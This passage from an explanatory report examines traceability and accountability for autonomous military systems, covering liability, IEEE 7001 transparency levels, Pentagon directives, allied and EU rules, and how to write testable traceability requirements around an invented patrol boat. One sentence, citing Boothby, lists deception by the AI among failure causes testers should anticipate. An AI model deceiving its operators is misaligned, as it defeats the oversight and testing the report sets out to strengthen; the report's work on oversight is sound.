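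Causation requires that the defect or fault materially contributed to the harm. Replay can show that the boat would have called the operator with a threshold of 0.80, but not that he would have answered and turned the boat in under a minute. Some explanation tools search for input changes that would have altered an output, but Buiten and colleagues warn that these tools do not yet separate causation from correlation well enough. The threshold's effect is easy to trace because the threshold is part of a written rule, but it is much harder to identify the shape or shadow that made a skiff resemble debris.

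A court may not always need to know exactly how the machine reached its decision. It might find the producer liable because nobody tested the system adequately for the environment where it was used. Buiten and colleagues want courts to reject the defence "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know" and to require producers to explain what they did about unpredictability.

### Testers, accident investigators and IEEE 7001

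Testers produce much of the evidence that reviewers and commanders use. They need to know the expected data and tasks well enough to reproduce them. In the Lieber Institute article, Boothby adds that testers must check whether a system reliably alerts its operator when it is not working as designed. He wants them to have a complete list of the possible causes of such failures, including hacking, manufacturing faults and deception by the AI. Testers cannot foresee every cause, just as designers cannot foresee every condition at sea, so a reviewer should at least find out what the testers left off the list.

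Accident investigators can use raw data and have time to analyse it, but they need more than a record of movements. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, driverless cars carried simple event recorders whose data showed what went wrong but not why.

The IEEE Standards Association, part of a professional body for engineers, published IEEE 7001-2021 to make transparency something people could specify and check. The standard covers five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The roboticist Alan Winfield had proposed the same five groups in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), where he also made the "radical proposition" that it should always be possible to find out why a system made a decision.

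Each group has its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the maximum achievable). An assessor checks whether the property a level requires is present. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, and the table follows its shortened definitions and worked examples.

| Group | What the levels require |
|---|---|
| Users | 1: a manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances. 2: an interactive version. 3: an answer to "why did you just do that?" 4: an answer to "what would you do if...?" 5: not defined |
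| Public and bystanders | 1: the system identifies itself as a machine. Higher levels: warnings, and information about the data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | Lower levels: a technical specification and evidence of how the designers checked the system. 3: a simulation model. Higher levels may add source code and the means to repeat the checks |
| Accident investigators | 1: a recording of the surroundings. 2: a timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs. 3: high-level decisions too, in a standard format. 4: the reasons for them. 5: tools for viewing the log |
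| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 1: certified quality management. 2: an ethical risk assessment. 3: processes of ethical governance. 4: complete audit trails for all three |

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a buyer learns very little from a supplier's claim of compliance alone. Winfield and colleagues call such a claim misleading and want suppliers to state a level for each group. The right level depends on the risk. In their fictional specification for a hospital cleaning robot, investigators get level 3 and lawyers level 4. Users get only the manual and the interactive guide, because the robot has few behaviours to explain.

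The standard's groups do not fit military needs exactly. Commanders have no group of their own, and level 4 for users, which covers "what would you do if...?", comes closest to their questions. The lawyers in the standard become involved after an accident, so a weapons reviewer's needs are closer to a certifier's. The levels for lawyers also describe the company's procedures, so a lawyer who wants to know what the boat did at 02:40 depends on the level its supplier reached for accident investigators.

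### Does lawful use require an explanation?

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) makes the best case that predictable behaviour is enough. Soldiers need to know when a weapon will work and when it won't, and training can teach them this without making them engineers. Nobody can say exactly what a drone or a soldier will do in an unmapped tunnel. It is enough that people can predict what the drone would do in a given situation.

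Wood also doubts that explanations would help during a mission. If the weapon is unsupervised, nobody is there to read them, and a list prepared in advance would be either too long to use or incomplete. An operator who does supervise it has little time, and the explanation may mislead him. In an example Wood takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a program marked the parts of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the parts that counted for "transverse flute", and the two sets of markings looked very similar. Wood considers it far more important to train people with the particular machine they will use, and plausible explanations might persuade an army that it can skip this training.

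Boothby, however, asks whether good test results are enough if a system might be "reaching those right answers for wrong reasons", as with the driverless vehicle that stops for a shade of red. Boothby adds that people can identify a human's mistakes and learn from them, but may be unable to find out what went wrong in an AI system. Salmanowitz thinks explanations could be useful in simulated trials, where they could show which cues a weapon relied on and so help testers judge whether it would also succeed in the field.

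The argument for testing depends heavily on how closely the trials match actual use. If a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, testers can say with about 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a system with exactly that rate would pass them all only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The calculation holds only for conditions like those in the trials, so if all 3,000 took place in daylight, it gives no failure rate for the harbour at 02:40.

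Wood is right that the operator's screen need not show a reason for each machine decision. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions do not require one, and people can comply with them if they can foresee the weapon's behaviour well enough. If the weapon has a learned component, though, knowing what that component relies on is part of the evidence that they can foresee its behaviour. Wood also assumes that states act in good faith, set their targeting parameters cautiously and do not let the system learn in the field, so his argument is weaker where any of these assumptions fails.

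The dispute matters less for traceability than it may seem. Wood accepts that explanations help engineers find out what went wrong after a mistake. Investigators and courts also work at that stage, and they need a record of the particular decision as well as an explanation. An army could reasonably do without a generated reason for every decision, but it would still need to keep the records.

### One decision, answered for each reader

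The table answers each reader's question about the invented boat's decision to hold course at 02:40. It adds two invented facts: the navy is thinking of arming boats of this type, and the boat's wake threw the man out of his skiff and broke his arm.

| Reader | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, at the time | What will it do next, and must I step in? | "Debris ahead. Holding course, passing very close in under a minute. Turn away?" |
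| Harbour commander | Should I send it out again, and with which settings? | Not at 0.60. At 0.80 it would have called the operator, though it may still misread low, unlit craft |
| Weapons reviewer | If armed, could it tell targets from other craft in its intended use? | This event casts doubt on that for small craft at night, but one error gives no failure rate. Approval needs tests of the current version in those conditions |
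| Legal adviser before an armed patrol | What must people verify for themselves? | Whether anyone is aboard or near a small contact, and whether the operator can stop an attack in time |
| Investigator of a suspected violation | Did anyone break the rules on attacks? | No, because there was no attack. If there had been one, the label and threshold would be only a start; the inquiry would also need to know what the operator and commander knew |
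| Civil court | Was there a defect or fault, and did it cause the injury? | The misreading may show a defect, and lowering the threshold may show fault. At 0.80 the boat would have called, but nobody has proved that the operator would have turned it in time |
| Tester | Can we reproduce the error, and how widely does it occur? | Replay the recorded frames on the same version, then vary the light, the distance and the type of craft |
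| Accident investigator | What should change to prevent another? | Train and test the component on low, unlit craft, and restrict how far an operator can lower the threshold |

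## Which rules demand traceability

Whether anyone had to store the threshold that the invented boat was using at 02:40 depends on who owns the boat, what it carries and where it works. Binding law, meaning treaties and statutes, applies whether or not the organisation running the system agrees to it. An internal order, such as a defence department's directive, binds the department's people, but the department can rewrite or waive it. A voluntary commitment binds its signatories only as far as they choose.

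Readers can find the duties for a particular system by starting with its owner and adding one feature at a time. An unarmed US Navy boat that ran entirely on written rules would fall outside both the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its AI principles. If the invented boat belonged to the US Navy, its learned component would bring in the AI principles, and adding a gun would bring in the weapons directive and a weapons review. If it instead belonged to an EU country's navy, which lent it to a civilian harbour authority for rescue work, the EU's AI Act might cover the rescue work but not the naval patrols. The duties also depend on the date, because officials changed several of these rules in 2026 or promised to.

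### Treaties and statutes on weapons

No weapons treaty in force mentions the traceability of a machine's decisions. Existing international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). That law's rules on weapons reviews and precautions depend on information about the weapon, and a state can hardly investigate a suspected war crime without records. But the law has no rule on logging, so each state decides which records to keep. A state whose weapon stored nothing might struggle to show that it had taken precautions.

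States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but neither they nor the conference settled its legal nature.

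About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Support looks wider in the UN General Assembly, where 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross.

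Press accounts of the conference focus on the instrument's legal status and do not make clear whether the experts' elements mention traceability. Even if the elements do mention it, they are not yet binding, and states have given themselves until 2028 to finish.

American statutes mostly make the Pentagon report to Congress. The defence act for fiscal 2024 gives the department 30 days to notify the defence committees of any change to its directive on autonomous weapons, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. LawAI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* lists a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models and a waiver policy for autonomous weapons among the notable provisions of the fiscal 2026 act. These duties concern models and programmes rather than records of what an individual boat did on a given night.

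The fiscal 2026 act also covers intelligence agencies. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, describes a section that requires agency heads to track and evaluate the performance of their AI, including its transparency, accountability and lawfulness. Shortly before Congress passed the act, Toh warned that such general criteria could become a box-checking exercise unless agencies translate them into concrete specifications. The same criticism applies to most of the military rules on traceability.

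More law may follow, although a bill or a committee vote does not itself create a duty. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) proposes requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a committee approved provisions on the subject.

### The Pentagon's own orders

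The US Department of Defense's main order on autonomous weapons is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and last updated it in January 2023. The administration has rebranded the department as the Department of War, and recent documents use both names.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Its designers have to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". They must also give trained operators a readily understandable interface that shows the system's status. The 2020 AI principle also calls for auditable methods and data sources. The directive's audit requirement covers technologies and data sources,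 so an official could satisfy its wording by keeping good files on the training data without recording any engagements.

Senior officials check compliance twice, before formal development begins and again before the weapon reaches the field. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

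Classification therefore decides how much scrutiny a weapon receives. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If the navy armed the invented boat and told operators to choose every target, the same software might not need the senior review. Afterwards, only a record of who selected each target could show that the operators had followed the instruction.

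A May 2021 memorandum covers military AI more broadly, armed or not. It reaffirms the ethical principles, including traceability, and sets six "tenets" for carrying them out: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce. Under the requirements tenet, officials should write responsible AI into a system's requirements. The trust tenet includes real-time monitoring and feedback from users.

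*Artificial Intelligence*, a US Government Accountability Office review published for Congress on October 14, 2026, explains who carries this out. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, sets policy and oversees the work. The military services and defense agencies do the work under a 2022 plan that lists 64 efforts. A program manager with a question about traceability therefore deals with both the Chief Officer's staff, who interpret the principle, and a service or agency, which has to find the money and staff to apply it.

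The office may have changed its name in the autumn of 2026. Soldier Systems Daily (2026) carried an announcement from a "Department of War Super Intelligence Office", which supports the Maven targeting software and promises that existing programs will continue "under the new banner". This is probably the same office, but the announcement is weak evidence.

The Pentagon's chief information officer approved an instruction on software development that uses the word traceability and specifies which records to keep. It took effect on September 8, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that use AI to generate or test software must record the models, their versions and the significant datasets in an evidence package resembling a software bill of materials, which is a list of a program's components. Developers remain accountable for the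 code, and people must review any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security.

If a supplier had used an AI tool to write the invented boat's rules, this record would help an investigator find out how an error got into the code. It covers how people made the software, so it would not include the boat's inputs or settings at 02:40.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy calling for an "AI-first" force. According to GAO, the strategy set new timelines for development and directed the department to measure how new AI affects missions. It also defined responsible AI as using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and it made a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it. A January 9 order required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms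 Control Today.

The strategy did not repeal the traceability principle, and GAO's October review treats the ethical principles and the six tenets as current guidance. But none of the changes that GAO describes concerns what operators understand or what records survive, and an official with a deadline now has a stronger reason to postpone work on both. Even if a vendor's usage policy no longer limits the lawful uses the military can make of a model, the model can still leave no record of why it labelled a skiff as debris.

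Directive 3000.09 may also change soon, if it hasn't already. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending on July 24, and it is unclear whether the department met the September 3 deadline. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should first check the Pentagon's directives website for a newer one. Because the directive could change every year, an investigator will need to know which edition applied on the day of an event, as well as which version of the software was in use.

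Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June 2026 about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the department would limit the harm if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing, or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Testing produces much of the evidence outsiders need to understand a weapon, so a revision that compressed testing could leave auditors with less evidence even if it kept the word "auditable".

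A memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on September 28 shows how pressure for speed affects paperwork. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete a weapons review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers will let operators use a system while others finish the longer-term documentation. Anyone who refuses a request has to sign an explanation.

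The 10 days may be enough for a lawyer who receives a complete file. Allowing documents to be finished later is the bigger risk to traceability, because the first operators could receive the weapon before a full account of its limits. The department reissued the memorandum as a "corrected copy" in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), so these terms need checking against the later version.

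### How far the Pentagon follows its own tenets

GAO found that the department's work on responsible AI was well behind its plans. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the 2022 plan remained incomplete in April 2026. In February, only three of the ten authorised positions in the division responsible for this work were filled. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

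The working council that handles shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, four parts of the Department of Defense had difficulties that more collaboration could have eased. The council also had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, although the department had told it in the 2022 plan to adopt one.

GAO also surveyed officials about 10 projects, including automatic target recognition. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. Six reported that their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

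The four answers could mean that the requirements contradicted the tenets or that they did not address them. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) words the finding differently, reporting that four respondents said no requirements matched the tenets. On that reading, the projects' requirements did not cover the subject. Either way, a tester would have no stated requirement on responsible AI to test against.

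These counts do not show how common the problem is. GAO selected the 10 cases, which made up fewer than 3% of the 378 uses of AI the department had reported by February 2026, and some were at an early stage. The survey dealt with the tenets in general and did not measure how many systems store the data behind a decision. The three "don't know" answers are probably the most worrying for a commander. If the people building a system cannot tell her whether anyone will monitor it, she can't count on hearing about its errors on earlier missions.

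Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a department instruction, although the department has signalled that people should implement them. This helps explain the uneven results. A program must comply with Directive 3000.09 to get the approval it needs to proceed, but no comparable requirement stops a program that neglects the tenets.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The department agreed with both, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes, but had carried out neither by October 22. Only eight days had passed since publication, so the four years without a charter are better evidence of the department's intentions. Staffing also directly affects the traceability principle, because "relevant personnel" cannot understand a system they haven't been taught about. Owen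 Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that the shortfall could make it harder to build AI literacy across the force.

### Allied rules and the Political Declaration

America's allies have written similar principles into documents of very different force.

| Rule | Force | Who must understand or record what | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
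| NATO's principle of explainability and traceability (2021) | Political commitment by the allies | AI applications must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures | NATO or the member states |
| UK's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) | Internal order of the Ministry of Defence | Defence teams must apply the ministry's AI principles, under which "relevant individuals" must understand systems and their outputs | A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major defence organisation |
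| Australian guidance on ethical AI in defence | Advice to project teams | People should be able to "rewind" a decision process | The project team, unless an order or a contract adopts the guidance |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Voluntary commitment by states | Methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation must be open to audit by "relevant defense personnel" | Each state, for itself |

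NATO combines explainability and traceability in one principle, and its definition covers explainability in more detail. A well-documented system could meet that definition without storing anything about a particular decision. The alliance revised its AI strategy in 2024 and kept the principles. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board helps members apply them but cannot order a national navy to change its boats. An officer in a member state should therefore look for the national rule that puts the principle into effect.

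In Britain that rule is JSP 936, a Joint Service Publication. The ministry separates mandatory direction from guidance in this series, so a reader can tell which instructions a team has to follow. The British principle also requires teams to make the means of understanding an explicit part of a system's design. That addresses the designers' choices before delivery, when a record of the threshold would still be easy to add. But the senior officer works for the organisation whose systems she oversees, so this check is not independent.

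The United States initiated the Political Declaration, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Its language on audits closely resembles that of Directive 3000.09. It also commits states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make sound judgements in context. No outside body inspects the states' records, and a state that breaks the commitment faces only political criticism.

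The Australian wording comes closest to decision traceability. To rewind a decision, the harbour commander's staff would need the inputs, the settings and the software version, which are most of the six links. The Australian wording is also the only entry in the table that starts from a particular decision, but it is the least binding.

The American principle, the British principle and the Political Declaration all use the word "relevant" without defining it, so a program manager who reads it narrowly could leave out a legal adviser. Someone who needs access should ask for a named role in the project's documents instead of relying on these texts.

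### Civil systems and the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act is binding and more detailed than any of the military rules. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed uses such as recruitment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and AI that is a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it.

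- Providers must write technical documentation before they sell the system, covering its design, data and testing, and keep it for 10 years.
- The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Providers must give deployers instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks, and how to collect and interpret its logs.
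- Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, resisting automation bias, and overriding or stopping it. Deployers must assign trained and competent people to do this.

National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties and can demand the documents and logs. An independent body must also assess the design of some systems before they are sold. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

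These duties don't apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. The Act therefore doesn't require a supplier selling a high-risk system at the end of 2026 to follow them, though the supplier may do so voluntarily or because a customer's contract requires it.

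The Act's logging duty also lets providers of most systems decide what their logs contain. It specifies only what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must contain the times of use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. This is close to a decision record, and providers of other systems could use it as a model.

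Six months is short for a legal dispute. Suppose the invented boat were a civil, high-risk system and the man in the skiff sued a year after the accident. The provider would still have the technical documentation, but the operator might lawfully have deleted the log that recorded the threshold, unless another law required him to keep it. The court could learn how the boat was supposed to work, but not what it did. An injured person's lawyer should therefore immediately ask the operator to preserve the logs.

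The Act excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. Because the use must be exclusive, the exclusion doesn't cover rescue work for which the invented navy lends its boat, and whoever arranges the loan has to make sure the boat complies with the Act. Whether the boat counts as high-risk would depend on its task and on the product laws that govern its equipment.

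Many civil machines that move by themselves also fall largely outside the Act. It leaves road vehicles, civil aircraft and marine equipment mainly to their own safety laws, though the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it next writes detailed rules under those laws. UN Regulation 157 already sets a more concrete record-keeping duty for some cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering, and requires the car to store the times when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Approval authorities check this before the model goes on sale. The stored events help an investigator establish whether the person or the system was driving, but they don't include how the software classified an obstacle.

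## Writing a requirement that can be tested

The buyer of an autonomous system has to define "traceable" as something a supplier can build and a tester can check. The Department of Defense guidebook for testers acknowledges that the five AI principles, including traceability, have "no clear and established standards" for implementation, testing or evaluation in autonomous systems. If the contract says only that "the system shall be traceable", the supplier and the tester can interpret it differently, and they will probably discover the difference after delivery. Naming one of IEEE 7001's levels would be better, but the levels set no time limit or success rate.

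### Too much detail, or too little

According to the guidebook, a set of requirements should in theory be enough for an outside company to design an acceptable system and for a test organisation to work out how to test it. Writing such requirements is manageable for hardware, power and communications, but often not for autonomous behaviour. In the guidebook's example, systems engineers want a robot arm to avoid the objects in its workspace while it grasps a tool.

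The team may specify the behaviour in such detail that the autonomy designer has nothing left to design. If its engineers lack expertise in autonomy, they are also likely to write conflicting rules, such as "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which conflict because a tool is an object. They could instead list the objects that the arm must avoid, but no list can include everything that might enter the workspace, and the requirement would allow the arm to hit anything they left out.

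The opposite mistake is for the team to strike out each statement about behaviour as "untestable" or "not specific enough" until only the most general one remains. The worry about vagueness is reasonable, but the designer can't tell from the remaining statement what the arm needs to do.

A traceability requirement can be too general or too specific. "The system shall be traceable" is too general. A contract for the invented patrol boat would be too specific if it required the boat to save 30 camera frames a second, in a named file format, for every type of contact listed in an annex. The supplier could comply fully and still store nothing about a type of contact missing from the annex, or about the threshold in force.

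The guidebook advises buyers to say what the system should do and leave the method to the designers, unless the method is itself a clear requirement. It also recommends setting measurable goals, specifying the minimum capability needed, checking for conflicts between requirements, and writing down the operating conditions that everyone is assuming. People often copy their assumptions from existing practice without noticing. A navy used to crewed boats might ask for a log entry at every change of course because a helmsman would have written one.

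### Six things to settle

For the invented boat, a first attempt might be: "An outside investigator, using only delivered records, shall recover all six links within four hours for 95% of course changes and operator calls." This is far better than "shall be traceable" because a tester could run a trial and count the successes. It specifies a reader, the decisions covered, the links needed, a time limit and a success rate. It still needs some changes, and it does not specify what evidence would show compliance.

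The requirement should define who must be able to understand the file, because a file that is clear to the supplier's engineer may be useless to everyone else. "Outside" should mean that the investigator has never worked for the supplier, and the contract should specify how much training the investigator gets. "Only delivered records" means that the investigator can't ask the designers what a logged number means, so the designers have to write the explanation down while they still remember it and deliver it with the boat.

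The draft requirement would have missed the event that the harbour commander asked about. At 02:40 the invented boat held its course and did not call the operator, and the supplier could have left that decision out of the records without breaking the contract. The requirement therefore has to cover choices that produce no visible change. It can't cover every pass through the software's loop, though, or the boat would record the same choice over and over. A workable rule is to count a decision when the boat first labels a contact, and again whenever the label or the boat's chosen response changes.

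It also helps to describe decisions by what they do instead of calling them "AI decisions". *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study of military testing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, reports that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked acquisition programs whether they involved AI. None responded, although the center's own count was several hundred. Budgets or politics may have influenced that result, but it suggests that programs could easily escape a duty attached to "AI systems". The study instead divides decisions into setting goals or constraints, defining the current situation, and choosing the next action. Labelling the skiff as debris was a decision about the current situation, and someone who thought only about steering might leave it out.

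The requirement needs tolerances, because an investigator who recovers a wrong threshold has not recovered the link. The threshold and version numbers must match exactly, but the boat's position might be acceptable within 10 metres. Testers also need their own evidence of what happened, such as an independent track of the boat and a note of the settings they entered. Otherwise they could only check whether the boat's records agreed with one another.

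**The time allowed.** If the investigator received the files at 03:00, a four-hour limit would give the commander an answer by 07:00, in time to decide about the next patrol. The four hours should start when the investigator receives the files, and getting them off the boat should have a separate limit. A four-hour limit would be useless to an operator with less than a minute to act, so his screen needs its own requirement.

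A 95% success rate allows 50 failures in 1,000 decisions, and the draft lets all 50 be close passes. That could easily happen if the recorder lost data whenever the boat was busiest. The buyer can prevent this by applying the rate separately to the most dangerous decisions.

A supplier's statement that the boat complies is weak evidence, and so is a demonstration on decisions the supplier picked. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of how US agencies buy AI, describes government-wide guidance from the Office of Management and Budget. Under that guidance, agencies should run independent evaluations on data that the vendor cannot access and that resemble actual use as closely as possible. For the invented boat, government testers would choose the decisions after the trial patrols and give them to the investigator without consulting the supplier. The number of decisions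 needed depends on how confident the testers want to be in the result.

The repaired requirement for the invented boat has six parts.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Reader | An investigator who has never worked for the supplier and has had two days' training with the records |
| Decisions covered | The first label given to each contact, and every later change in the label or in the boat's response; holding course counts as a response |
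| Links needed | All six, within stated tolerances, from delivered records and documents alone |
| Time allowed | Four hours from receipt of the files |
| Success rate | 95% of all decisions, and 95% of those about contacts that pass within 50 metres |
| Evidence | A trial on decisions that government testers choose and the supplier does not see beforehand |

### Why 99% for each link is too low

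The supplier of the invented boat might report that each of the six links is 99% complete, which sounds comfortably above 95%. But the investigator needs all six for the same decision. If a gap in one link makes a gap in another no more or less likely, the proportion of decisions with a complete record is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941.

That is 94.1%, so the boat fails to meet the 95% requirement. To reach 95%, each link has to be complete for a proportion p of decisions, where p⁶ = 0.95, so p is about 99.15%. The supplier can lose no more than about one entry in 117 for each link, instead of one in 100.

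Gaps in real records are often connected. If one failed disk destroys all six links for the same decisions, and each link is 99% complete, 99% of decisions have complete records. If no two gaps fall on the same decision, the six 1% losses add up to 6%, leaving 94% of decisions with complete records. A buyer who doesn't want to argue about how the gaps will overlap can require each link to be 99.17% complete, which ensures complete records for at least 95% of decisions.

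Investigators can fail even when the record is complete. Suppose they finish correctly and on time with 98% of the complete records they receive. To achieve 95% overall, the boat must produce complete records for about 96.9% of decisions (0.95 ÷ 0.98), which means about 99.5% for each link if the gaps are independent. The requirement lets the supplier choose whether to meet the target by improving the recorder or by making the records easier to read.

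### Who has to be in the room

No single person is likely to know enough to fill in the six parts. The Department of Defense guidebook says that people with expertise in testing autonomous behaviour should help to write the requirements, instead of receiving them when they are finished. The guidance from the Office of Management and Budget calls for a team with expertise in fields including acquisition, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, budgeting, data and law. The list that GAO gives leaves room for other fields "as necessary", but it doesn't name the people who will operate or command the system. The invented boat's requirement would need contributions from all of these people:

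- The operator knows which settings people change on a dull night, and why.
- The commander knows which decisions she will have to answer for, and how soon.
- The legal adviser knows what an inquiry would ask and how long the records must last.
- An accident investigator knows what was missing from the records of earlier accidents.
- An autonomy engineer knows which values exist inside the software and what it would cost to save them.
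- The tester can say whether anyone could measure the result.
- The security officer decides who may read the records and where they can be stored.
- The contracting officer turns the result into deliverables, rights and payments.

Most programs will struggle to assemble this group. Officials at all five agencies that GAO studied reported trouble getting access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers. Staff on one Department of Veterans Affairs project said that limited technical expertise had made it hard to set effective criteria for choosing a vendor. If some people can attend only briefly, the tester and the autonomy engineer should probably stay for the drafting, because that is when a flaw such as the robot arm's conflicting rules is easiest to catch. Someone can collect the operator's and commander's needs in interviews.

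### Following a requirement in both directions

A year later, a program manager under pressure might want to change four hours to four days. If nobody recorded that the figure came from the commander's morning decision, the manager won't know whom to ask or what the change would break.

Gotel and Finkelstein studied this kind of loss in *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994), drawing on empirical work with more than 100 practitioners. They distinguished pre-specification traceability, which connects a written requirement to the people, needs and reasons behind it, from post-specification traceability, which connects it to the design, code and tests. They found that most problems blamed on poor requirements traceability came from the pre-specification part. The study predates modern machine learning, but it concerns how organisations lose track of their reasons, and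 there is little reason to think that autonomous systems have changed this.

Engineers usually keep these connections in a trace matrix, a table they can read in both directions. The matrix below covers part of the invented boat.

| Requirement | Origin | Where the boat implements it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: call the operator about any contact whose highest score is below the threshold | Commander, who wants a person to judge doubtful contacts | Third rule in the decision software | Passed |
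| R2: store the threshold in force with each decision | Accident investigator | Settings recorder | None yet |
| R3: recognise small, unlit craft at night | Operator | Recognition component, model 7 | Passed |
| None | Unknown | Steering code that avoids sharp turns to save fuel | None |

An engineer who reads the matrix forwards from each requirement finds that nobody has tested R2. When she reads it backwards from the code, she finds a steering function that corresponds to no requirement. This is the undocumented fuel-saving feature from an earlier example, which made the boat turn late. A matrix that runs only forwards would not reveal it, because there is no requirement to trace it from.

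### When there is no line of code to point to

The third column of the matrix traces R1 to a rule that a programmer wrote and a reviewer can read. It traces R3 to a model that learned its patterns from training data, so no line of the model contains an instruction to recognise a skiff. The matrix doesn't show this difference, so R3 looks as sound as R1.

Passing a test doesn't prove that a system meets the requirement. Porter and colleagues describe a driverless car that learns in places where the ground rises at the edge of the road, for example at a kerb. The car could learn to detect the rise and appear to recognise the road's edge, but it would drive off a cliff, where the ground doesn't rise. If the test roads also had kerbs, the car's trace matrix would be complete, with a requirement, a component and a passed test, but it wouldn't show this fatal fault.

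Aviation has to face this problem because its certification relies on tracing requirements down to lines of code. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviews the existing standards and explains why engineers can't rely on them for AI. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 and have since drafted a standard, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, for aircraft systems that use machine learning.

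The approach taking shape in aviation puts data where the line of code used to be. Engineers start with the function they want, define the conditions in which it must work, and derive requirements for the training and test data from those conditions. They then record which data produced which version of the model. For R3 on the invented boat, the chain could look like this:

| Step | Invented entry for R3 |
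|---|---|
| Function | Label unlit craft under 6 metres long as vessels |
| Conditions | At night, with and without a moon, at 50 to 500 metres, in waves up to 1 metre |
| Data requirement | At least 2,000 images of such craft, with at least 500 from moonless nights, each with a known source and a checked label |
| Data used | Dataset 12: 2,140 images, 35 of them from moonless nights |
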